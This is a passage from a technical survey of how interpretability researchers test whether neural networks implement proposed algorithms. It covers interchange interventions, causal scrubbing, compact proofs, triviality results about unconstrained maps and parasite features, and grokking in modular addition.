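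These are the best of three runs, measured on the data DAS used to find the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the task. DAS could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could in networks whose layers were far wider than their input, much as probes can succeed on wide untrained layers. A high score on a wide layer therefore needs to be confirmed on new data.

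Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a network stores. Geiger and colleagues tested a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS found a perfect match between this algorithm and the network. But within the coordinates that DAS had matched to the relation between the words, the researchers found separate encodings of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Patching these coordinates transferred the relation by transferring both words, so the network might not have worked out the relation until later.

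They ran the same check on the same-or-different network. The coordinates for $B_1$ did not contain the first object's identity, and the score stayed at chance. This result is much better evidence that the network had computed whether the objects matched.

### Four hypotheses about a language model

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues were the first to apply the method to a large general-purpose language model. They used Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. In a typical prompt, they told Alpaca to say yes only if something cost between $1.30 and $8.55, then gave a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly.

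The researchers proposed four algorithms that would each answer every question correctly. They searched for each algorithm's variables at many positions in the prompt and in seven layers, using a variant of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable.

| What the algorithm works out first | Best accuracy | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.5 |
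| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| The two limits as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.6 |

The two algorithms that compare the price with a limit do much better than the others. One is a less detailed version of the other, so they are compatible. The accuracy can exceed 85% because a patch sometimes moves the model out of a state that would have led to a mistake.

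Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rotations worked in new settings. A rotation learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 for prices between 2.51 and 5.51. Rotations scored 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On a LLaMA model with random weights, the search found a rotation with 69% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 0% in every new setting. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the original scores that a model follows the algorithm.

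The four algorithms never make mistakes, whereas Alpaca makes many. Someone could raise the score by adding exceptions to the algorithm until it reproduced the model's errors. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that if the algorithm counts a certain pair of different objects as "the same", then a network that does so too is following the algorithm correctly and misrepresents nothing. We can call the network's state an error only if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits the network less well. They suggest that this preference may be justified if the simpler algorithm better predicts what the network will do in new cases.

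### Looking for the carry

The evidence that language models carry digits when they add is much weaker. Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry in two-digit addition and found results at chance for Gemma 2 and only faint signs of success for Llama 3.1. They suggest that the two models may differ because only Llama treats a whole number as one token, and that both models may lack a variable for the carry.

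Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested a more recent model, Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights, on longer sums that the model worked out in writing. Dalton could read the carry into each column with probes, and then tried to change the carry, using pairs of sums in which a different carry should alter one digit of the answer without affecting the others. On 64 new pairs, DAS produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the finished model and 1.6% for an earlier stage of its training. Replacing all the activations of one layer for the eight tokens just before the column's calculation never produced the predicted answer.

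Dalton lists several possible reasons, including a carry spread over many places, a nonlinear encoding, a search in the wrong location and a wrong assumption about the algorithm, but the experiments don't show which are correct. A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that store sequences differently, but they knew of no such case in a pretrained language model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which methods with nonlinear components were substantially better at locating variables. However, a positive result is less informative when the map is more flexible, and Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm will fit if the map has no limits. Researchers still use DAS with rotations, for instance to study pronouns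 in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026).

Nobody has shown, then, that Llama 3.1 carries, although it gets almost every two-digit sum right.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far use changes that should alter the answer in a particular way. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead uses changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis matches parts of the network to steps of an algorithm, and everything it leaves out counts as irrelevant.

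The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that the hypothesis mentions, it picks a random input on which the corresponding step of the algorithm has the same value, and uses that input to compute the part's activations. For the other parts, it uses any random input. It repeats this for everything that feeds into the parts it has just replaced, so a single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs.

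In the same-or-different network, for instance, the first pair in the input (1, 1, 1, 0) matches and the second does not. The procedure might take $h_1$ and $h_2$ from an input that begins with (0, 0), and $h_3$ and $h_4$ from one that ends with (0, 1). The first layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), and the output is still 0.01. If $h_1$ and $h_2 $ had encoded which objects were in the pair, and later layers had used this, the answer could have changed.

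Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether every bracket in a string has a partner. Its hypothesis was that two heads test whether the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of both kinds, and a third head tests whether any closing bracket comes too early. A hypothesis scores 100% if the network performs as well as before and 0% if it performs as badly as it does when the labels are shuffled. This one scored 88% when it included details of how the first two heads work, 84% when it included details of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both.

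The most detailed hypothesis scores lowest because it allows the most replacements. Researchers therefore have to weigh a score against how specific the hypothesis is. The hypothesis that every activation matters would score 100% because it allows no replacements, but it would explain nothing.

Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In the same study, a simple account of these heads in a two-layer network recovered only 35% of the network's performance. A revised account, in which the heads compare three consecutive tokens and use information from several additional routes, recovered 86%.

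Causal scrubbing can miss errors in a hypothesis. It cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data, and it can favour an incomplete hypothesis. Redwood Research's example is the negative name mover heads in GPT-2, which lower the score of the correct name. A hypothesis that ignores these heads can seem to explain more of the network's performance than it does.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later commented that the negative results were the work's core contribution. These results led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network outside toy examples, and that other researchers had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several tiny networks, including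 one that performs modular addition.

### Compact proofs

Patching and scrubbing usually test a sample of inputs. Someone who understands an algorithm should also be able to prove that it works without trying every case. Consider a network that adds two-digit numbers. If it computes the ones digit of the answer and the carry from the ones digits alone, and the rest of the answer from the tens digits and the carry, then 262 checks would cover all 8,100 sums: 100 for the pairs of ones digits and 162 for the combinations of two tens digits and a carry. A lookup table would need all 8,100 checks, because each row could be wrong independently of the others.

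Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a test. They write a program $C$ that calculates a number from a network's weights, and prove that for every network $\mathcal{M}$ of the given design

$$C(\mathcal{M}) \le \text{accuracy}(\mathcal{M}).$$

Running the program on a particular network then gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A good explanation should make the program fast and keep this minimum close to the true accuracy. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the proof has to assume the worst case for that part.

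Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. They give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A faster one runs it only on sequences with at most three different numbers. The researchers proved that the network must correctly handle a sequence like (3, 50, 17, 8) if it correctly handles the simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, including (3, 50, 3, 8) and (17, 50, 17, 8). They call this proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of how many possible numbers there are. Still faster proofs use more of the explanation, such as the finding that the attention a number gets depends almost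 entirely on its size.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Faster than cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Faster than cubic, with cruder estimates | 34.9% | 2 million |

The proof that checks every sequence gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding of the network. The cubic proof's guarantee is less than five percentage points lower, even though the proof uses about four million times fewer operations, which is strong evidence that its assumptions about the network are right. The drop to 70.2% shows that the rest of the explanation is less exact. Guarantees also tended to be better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, but even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, fit explained only 41% of the variation.

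*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, because the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. So far this has worked on very small networks. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had one attention head and no MLPs, and their explanation still leaves small errors in several of the matrices that the network multiplies together. These errors largely cancel out in the real network, but unless the proof shows why, it has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up, and the guarantee becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would make the problem worse in networks with many layers.

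## Why one network can pass the tests for many algorithms

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher must choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. If any map is allowed, there may always be one that makes the network pass the test. Philosophers raised this problem about ordinary physical objects long before it came up for neural networks.

### Does a rock add?

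Geiger, Harding and Icard begin with an early account of computation that they find in Hilary Putnam's work from 1967. On this account, a physical system runs an algorithm if we can pair its states with the algorithm's states so that the paired states occur in the same order. Putnam himself in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this standard is trivial because almost any object would meet it for almost any algorithm.

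Suppose a rock lies in the sun for four minutes and gets warmer. We can pair its state in the first minute with "add 7 and 4", the next with "write 1 and carry 1", the next with "add 2, 6 and the carried 1", and the last with "answer 91". The rock goes through these states in the right order, so by the early account it has added 27 and 64. If we paired the same states with four chess moves instead, then by the same account the rock would have played those moves.

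The pairing has two obvious faults. It covers only what the rock did, not what it would have done with 21 + 64, and it pairs each step with the state of the whole rock, so no part of the rock holds the carry. In 1996, David Chalmers addressed both faults by requiring that each component of the algorithm's state have its own counterpart in the physical system, and that the causal relations between these counterparts match those in the algorithm. If the ones digits had been 1 and 4, some part of a system that carries would have been in a different state, and this would have changed the tens digit.

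Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's reply into an experiment. It assigns separate activations to each variable in an algorithm and checks what happens when those activations change. The rock would fail this test. Three results from 2025 and 2026 concern networks that pass it, even though the algorithm is one of many that fit or has nothing to do with how the network works.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

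In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They chose networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation and test it.

Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each one. An interpretation consists of a cut-off for each unit, which divides its activations into 0 and 1, and a logical operation for the unit, such as AND or OR. It is valid if applying each unit's operation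 to the values of the units that feed into it always gives the unit's own value. The circuits had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of units that could hold its variables. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

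A second network of the same size shows where some of the ambiguity comes from. One of its units has three levels of activation, which is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a low cut-off, the unit computes "not both", and with a high cut-off, it computes "neither". A neighbouring unit behaves in the same way. In some valid interpretations, the first unit computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither", and in others they swap roles. Someone looking at the activations might instead say that both units track how many inputs are 1. This description covers both of the others, but Méloux and colleagues could not find it because they allowed only variables with two values.

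The totals also include some interpretations that differ only slightly. In one pair, the only difference is how the output unit would respond to a combination of activations that none of the four possible inputs produces. The patching tests were more selective. This second network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, but only four of 56 logical formulas for XOR passed every patching test. Patching therefore ruled out 52 algorithms that give the right answers, but it didn't narrow the choice to one.

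Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered these counts, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four operations.

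These networks are far simpler than language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they think anyone who expects this should explain why. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The many circuits for one copying task in the Pythia models also suggest that size does not solve the problem. Preferring simple explanations does not settle the matter either, since it is hard to see why one extra unit should disqualify a completely different account of the mechanism.

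### Maps without limits

Méloux and colleagues matched an algorithm's variables with whole units in the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the activations before matching them with variables. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex maps between activations and variables.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

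- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second one, if we ignore numerical rounding.

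The addition example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose we want to prove that some layer stores a carry. Every sum produces different activations there, so an unlimited map can rewrite each activation vector as a number, which is 1 if the sum has a carry and 0 if not, and a label that identifies the sum. Now we copy the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 into the run on 27 + 64. The result is "27 + 64, no carry". No real sum matches this description, so we can choose which activations the map turns it back into, and we choose ones that make the network answer 81. If we do this for every combination, the network passes every test even if it never computes a carry, because the map contains a table of the right results. The same network would also pass as one that computes 27 + 64 by adding 30 to 64 and subtracting 3.

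Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this as an even stronger triviality argument than the ones about physical objects, because it still holds under the causal conditions that were meant to block those arguments.

Such a map may be hard to find even though a theorem proves it exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They used a reversible neural network of adjustable size for the nonlinear ones. They first returned to the same-or-different task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. With rotations, the scores for the algorithm that compares each pair fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With nonlinear maps, the scores were almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent finding about where the network stores these comparisons depended on the choice of map. Nonlinear maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.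 The scores for one algorithm, which stores the first object until the last step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that these scores were low because the reversible network was too small to learn the right map.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learn this task, yet the researchers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size, with random weights. The untrained models cannot do the task, so they do not even meet the last condition of the theorem, and the map must have supplied the solution.

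But the maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. The rotation that Wu and colleagues found in a LLaMA model with random weights also failed in new settings. A map that works as a lookup table would fail in this way, because it has no entries for new cases.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice a dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they assume that the network encodes its variables linearly and will miss any that it encodes differently. If they allow every map, a positive result means nothing. Researchers faced the same problem when they debated simple and complex probes, and never settled it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while complex maps scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linear maps seem more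 trustworthy, but that they cannot support this intuition with an argument. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter et al., 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps does not solve the problem, because a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation. One, the discriminative direction, separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it. The other, the steering direction, changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it.

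Patching a single direction $\phi$ both reads and writes along that direction. With a general linear map, the two can come apart. Swapping one coordinate then amounts to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + w\,(r^\top h_{\text{source}} - r^\top h_{\text{base}}),$$

where the patch reads the difference between the two inputs along $r$ and writes it along $w$. The only restriction is that $r^\top w = 1$.

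Imagine a network in which an activation $u$ is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but no later layer uses it. Another activation, $v$, varies in other kinds of text but stays at 0 when the network adds. If $v$ drops below −1.5, the answer falls by 10, and if it rises above 1.5, the answer goes up by 10. Let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching from 18 + 11, where $(u, v) = (-1, 0)$, into 27 + 64, where it is $(1, 0)$, gives

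$$(1, 0) + (1, 1) \times (-1 - 1) = (-1, -2).$$

Because $v$ is now below −1.5, the answer changes from 91 to 81, as the carrying algorithm predicts. The reverse patch changes 29 to 39. A patch between two sums that both have a carry changes nothing. The network passes every test for the carry, although it never uses $u$ when it adds.

A rotation works less well here because it must read and write along the same direction. The best direction is the diagonal, which moves $v$ by only half the difference in $u$. In this example $v$ would reach −1, which isn't enough. A rotation would succeed if the groups were further apart along $u$, or if a smaller push along $v$ were enough. Sutter and colleagues prove that parasite features exist for linear maps whenever the network has a discriminative direction, a steering direction and enough separation. Enough separation means that inputs in the same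 group lie close together, so that swapping between them doesn't accidentally change the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

The subspace patching illusion is a special case of a parasite feature, in which the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the network's output and the steering direction is dormant. In other parasite features, the steering direction can be active on other inputs. The patched activations may then look like ones the network normally produces, so checking for unnatural activations can miss the problem.

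To show that this happens in a real model, the researchers invented a rule that no competent model of English would follow, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one, so "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". They looked for this rule in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights and found a map under which patching the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the plural verb. In another test, they used a text's topic, food or entertainment, to control whether the model's output was positive or negative.

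### The carry in Llama 3.1 8B

Nobody would propose the rule about men and women as an explanation of a model, so it does little harm that the rule passes the tests. The carry matters more because researchers seriously suspected that language models use it. Rotations had failed to locate the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, so Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates. They patched one of these two coordinates at the last token of the prompt, and this worked well in several layers. A successful patch from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 changes the answer from 91 to 81.

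By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the model adds by carrying. The researchers then removed both coordinates from the activations at layer 20, where patching had worked best, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. The supposed carry has a necessity score of about 0.003. A model that lost its only record of the carry and always assumed there was none would get only about 55% of sums right.

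To see how the patch worked, they moved the activations for randomly chosen sums to points all over the plane spanned by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. If the plane really encodes the carry, sums with a carry should lie in one region and sums without one in another, and moving a sum to the other region should change the answer by 10.

In Llama, the two groups of sums were clearly separated along one diagonal of the plane, but both lay in an area where the answer did not change. The areas where the answer went up or down by 10 were separated along the perpendicular diagonal. Moving a sum straight from one group to the other would therefore not have changed the answer. The patch worked because it also pushed the activations sideways, as in the example with $u$ and $v$. For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on a feature that Pythia would be expected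 to use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and each group of sentences lay inside the area for its own verb form.

The right angle is only a warning sign, because two directions at right angles could still work together in later layers. Sutter and colleagues define parasite features as joining "causally independent" directions, but give only informal conditions for that independence. The ablation isn't conclusive either, since other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. The case is convincing because these two findings agree and a third supports them. With the same kind of map, the researchers could use the carry to change the answer by numbers other than 10. No method of addition would do that, so successful patching here is weak evidence about how the model adds.

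These results count against this plane, not against the hypothesis that Llama carries, since the model may encode the carry nonlinearly.

### Asking an explanation to predict new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the triviality results by separating the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether the algorithm explains what the network does. For implementation, they accept a minimal standard that very many algorithms may meet. They see this as a benefit because each suitable map shows how to control the network. In their view, the proof by Sutter and colleagues even provides a method for constructing the interventions.

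The same-or-different task shows how permissive the standard is. The usual algorithm compares each pair of objects and then compares the two results. A circuit could instead compute the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and separately record whether the first pair matches. No part of this circuit compares the second pair. But we can work out whether the second pair matches by checking whether the record agrees with the answer, and the standard allows a reversible map to do the same. Under this map, the circuit counts as implementing the usual algorithm. But to intervene on the first comparison, we would have to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, not just change a number.

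Many people would deny that this circuit really follows the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this reaction is about explanation. The map would be enough if we only wanted to account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. In practice, we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want an explanation that helps us predict what it will do in other cases, or after more training. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the child should also solve it with up and down arrows, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. If a child who can tell them apart still fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

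They cite 2025 experiments by Huang and colleagues as evidence that variables inside language models can support such predictions. The price task that Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca, for example, can be varied by stating the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Huang and colleagues found that locating causal variables with linear maps helped predict how models behave on variations like these, including some on which other prediction methods might fail. Roughly, models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

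This standard handles unlimited maps well, since they failed as soon as the names changed. It may not exclude parasite features, because Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on held-out data and patching still worked. Someone who used the false carry to predict the results of further patches would do well. But they couldn't expect to use it to predict when the model will get a sum wrong without any intervention, because the model's answers hardly depend on it. The requirement therefore has to cover the network's ordinary behaviour on new inputs as well as its behaviour when patched.

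### Restricting the maps

Other replies try to limit which maps are allowed. Sutter and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing the allowed maps case by case. Researchers who have reason to think a network encodes a variable linearly can use only linear maps, while others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The 2026 paper still favours trying more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided researchers then check whether the feature is parasitic.

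Controls from the probing literature help with only part of this problem. In 2024, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction. If a map does as well with meaningless labels as with real ones, it is flexible enough to produce the result by itself. But random labels would probably not expose the false carry in Llama, since the activations do separate sums with a carry from sums without one. A better control would keep the real property and pair it with an absurd effect, such as changing the answer by 7. If patching produces the absurd effect just as well as the sensible one, its success with the sensible one is weak evidence.

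*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves which differences between maps are harmless when each concept has its own block of coordinates in the representation. One can transform the coordinates within a block in any reversible way, and rearrange coordinates as long as one keeps track of where each block went, without breaking any causal abstraction built on the blocks. Every other reversible transformation breaks at least one such abstraction.

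Their example has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Suppose we replace $x_1$ with $y_1$, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, and keep $y_2 = x_2$. This loses no information, but setting $x_1$ to 0 in the old description now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$. An intervention that set a variable to a constant now depends on another variable. Two researchers can therefore treat their results as the same finding if their maps differ only within blocks. If their maps mix the blocks, they may disagree about what the network computes, and the theorem does not determine which of them is right.

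### Treating explanations as equivalent

If many explanations fit a network, some may be the same explanation in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two readings of the XOR units are still different, because a unit with only two levels of activation could compute "not both" without computing "neither".

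Sun and Toneva use the idea to test whether two networks work in the same way without first saying what that way is. They create variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Each of $n$ rounds makes this comparison once for each network, and $s$ counts how often the variant is at least as close. The score is

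$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the two networks work alike, the variant should be closer about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

One experiment tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, were each turned into 100 different transformers. Networks built from the same program had high scores with each other. Networks built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks built from the counting programs, so the score also reflects how similar two methods are.

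On the task of choosing a name, pairs of GPT-2 models scored 0.73 on average, pairs of Pythia models 0.92, and pairs from different families 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that found one circuit across the GPT-2 models and another across the Pythia models. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models. The method could save work, since an explanation of a small model might also hold for a large one. But it requires a circuit to start with, and if researchers have misunderstood the small model, a high score would lead them to apply the same mistake to the large one.

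### Stating the assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask interpretability researchers to change how they report their methods, not the methods themselves. Economists who claim that a policy caused an effect are expected to state the assumptions that let them infer the cause from the data. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to similarly state whether their claim is causal, how the evidence identifies the cause and under which assumptions. They also want researchers to test at least one of these assumptions and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false.

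Patching typically assumes that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate pathways that are otherwise dormant, and that the score measures the property of interest. Causal abstraction assumes, among other things, that the search finds genuine alignments and not statistical accidents. The Llama result shows why stating such assumptions can matter. A paper that reported only the patching accuracy would have seemed to confirm that the model carries when it adds. If the paper had also stated the assumption that the model uses the patched coordinates in addition, readers would have known to ask for the ablation.

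Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them in passing. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three more did so with some caveats. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and one person classified them. Two people classified a further 30 papers, but they worked mainly from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to list assumptions, and they agreed on how much each paper disclosed only 57% of the time. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on them, because a reader who doesn't know which maps a researcher allowed can't tell what a score of 100% means.

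## Telling a general rule from memory and shortcuts

Even if several algorithms fit a network, experiments may still reveal what kind of procedure it uses. A network can get sums right in at least three ways:

- Stored cases: it has a separate answer for each sum it has seen, like a lookup table.
- Partial heuristics: it combines many small rules that each cover only some sums or only narrow down the answer, such as "two odd numbers have an even sum" or "about 30 plus about 60 is about 90".
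- One rule: it takes the same steps for every sum, like a person who carries.

Ablation can in principle distinguish memorised answers, heuristics and general rules. Deleting a row from a table of memorised answers ruins one sum. Deleting a heuristic about odd numbers should mainly harm sums of odd numbers. Deleting the step that works out the carry should harm sums with a carry in general, including those that never appeared in training. The effects are harder to separate in real networks, which spread memories over many units and can use all three methods at once. Researchers have separated memory from rules most clearly in small networks, where they could watch a rule replace memorised answers.

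### Delayed generalisation

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4, the remainder after dividing 16 by 12. In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this often kept doing badly on new examples long after they had learned the training examples perfectly, then improved sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

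Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking, a delayed jump in accuracy on unseen data, in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

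The networks generalised only with regularisation, usually weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

### Adding angles

After training, the network placed each number on a circle and added the angles. Adding hours on a clock works the same way. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. These add up to 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4.

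The network describes a position on the circle by its cosine and sine, so it needs a way to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle from those of the two original angles. Trigonometry provides one. For two angles $\theta$ and $\varphi$,

$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. The angle for a number $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by

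$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

One frequency would be enough in theory, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, this wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

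### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Memorised answers should involve waves of all frequencies, because they have no common pattern. When Nanda and colleagues applied the transform to the weights that turn each number into a vector, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable effect, and later parts of the network used five of these.

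The activations also fitted this account. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. The researchers also identified ten directions in the MLP's activations that should encode the cosine and sine of the summed angle at the five frequencies. The predicted waves explained 93–98% of the variation along these directions.

They then tested whether the network used these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse. Removing every frequency except those five reduced the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, by 70%. Replacing the activations of the 433 units with the values predicted by the formulas left accuracy unchanged. When the ten directions were removed from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

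This is unusually good evidence, because the account predicts both what the network needs and what it can do without. The evidence is weakest on how the network multiplies the cosines and sines. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate that step.

### The rule formed before test accuracy rose

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they used two measures to look for them in earlier versions of the network. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it is low if the rule works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, so it is low if the network can still answer from memory.

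For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, which means the network was memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, ordinary training and test loss hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to rely on the rule even for pairs it had already memorised. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from those answers, which drowned out the rule.

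For thousands of passes, the same weights contained both a memory of the training pairs and a rule that covered every pair. Test accuracy was a poor guide to whether the rule was present. But the two measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so someone training a network for the first time can't use them as an early warning. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

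### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the network seemed to make it use a different procedure. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the method of adding angles the Clock. In one version, they fixed the attention to give every position the same weight. This version also placed the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but it appeared to use the midpoint between the two numbers, a method they called the Pizza.

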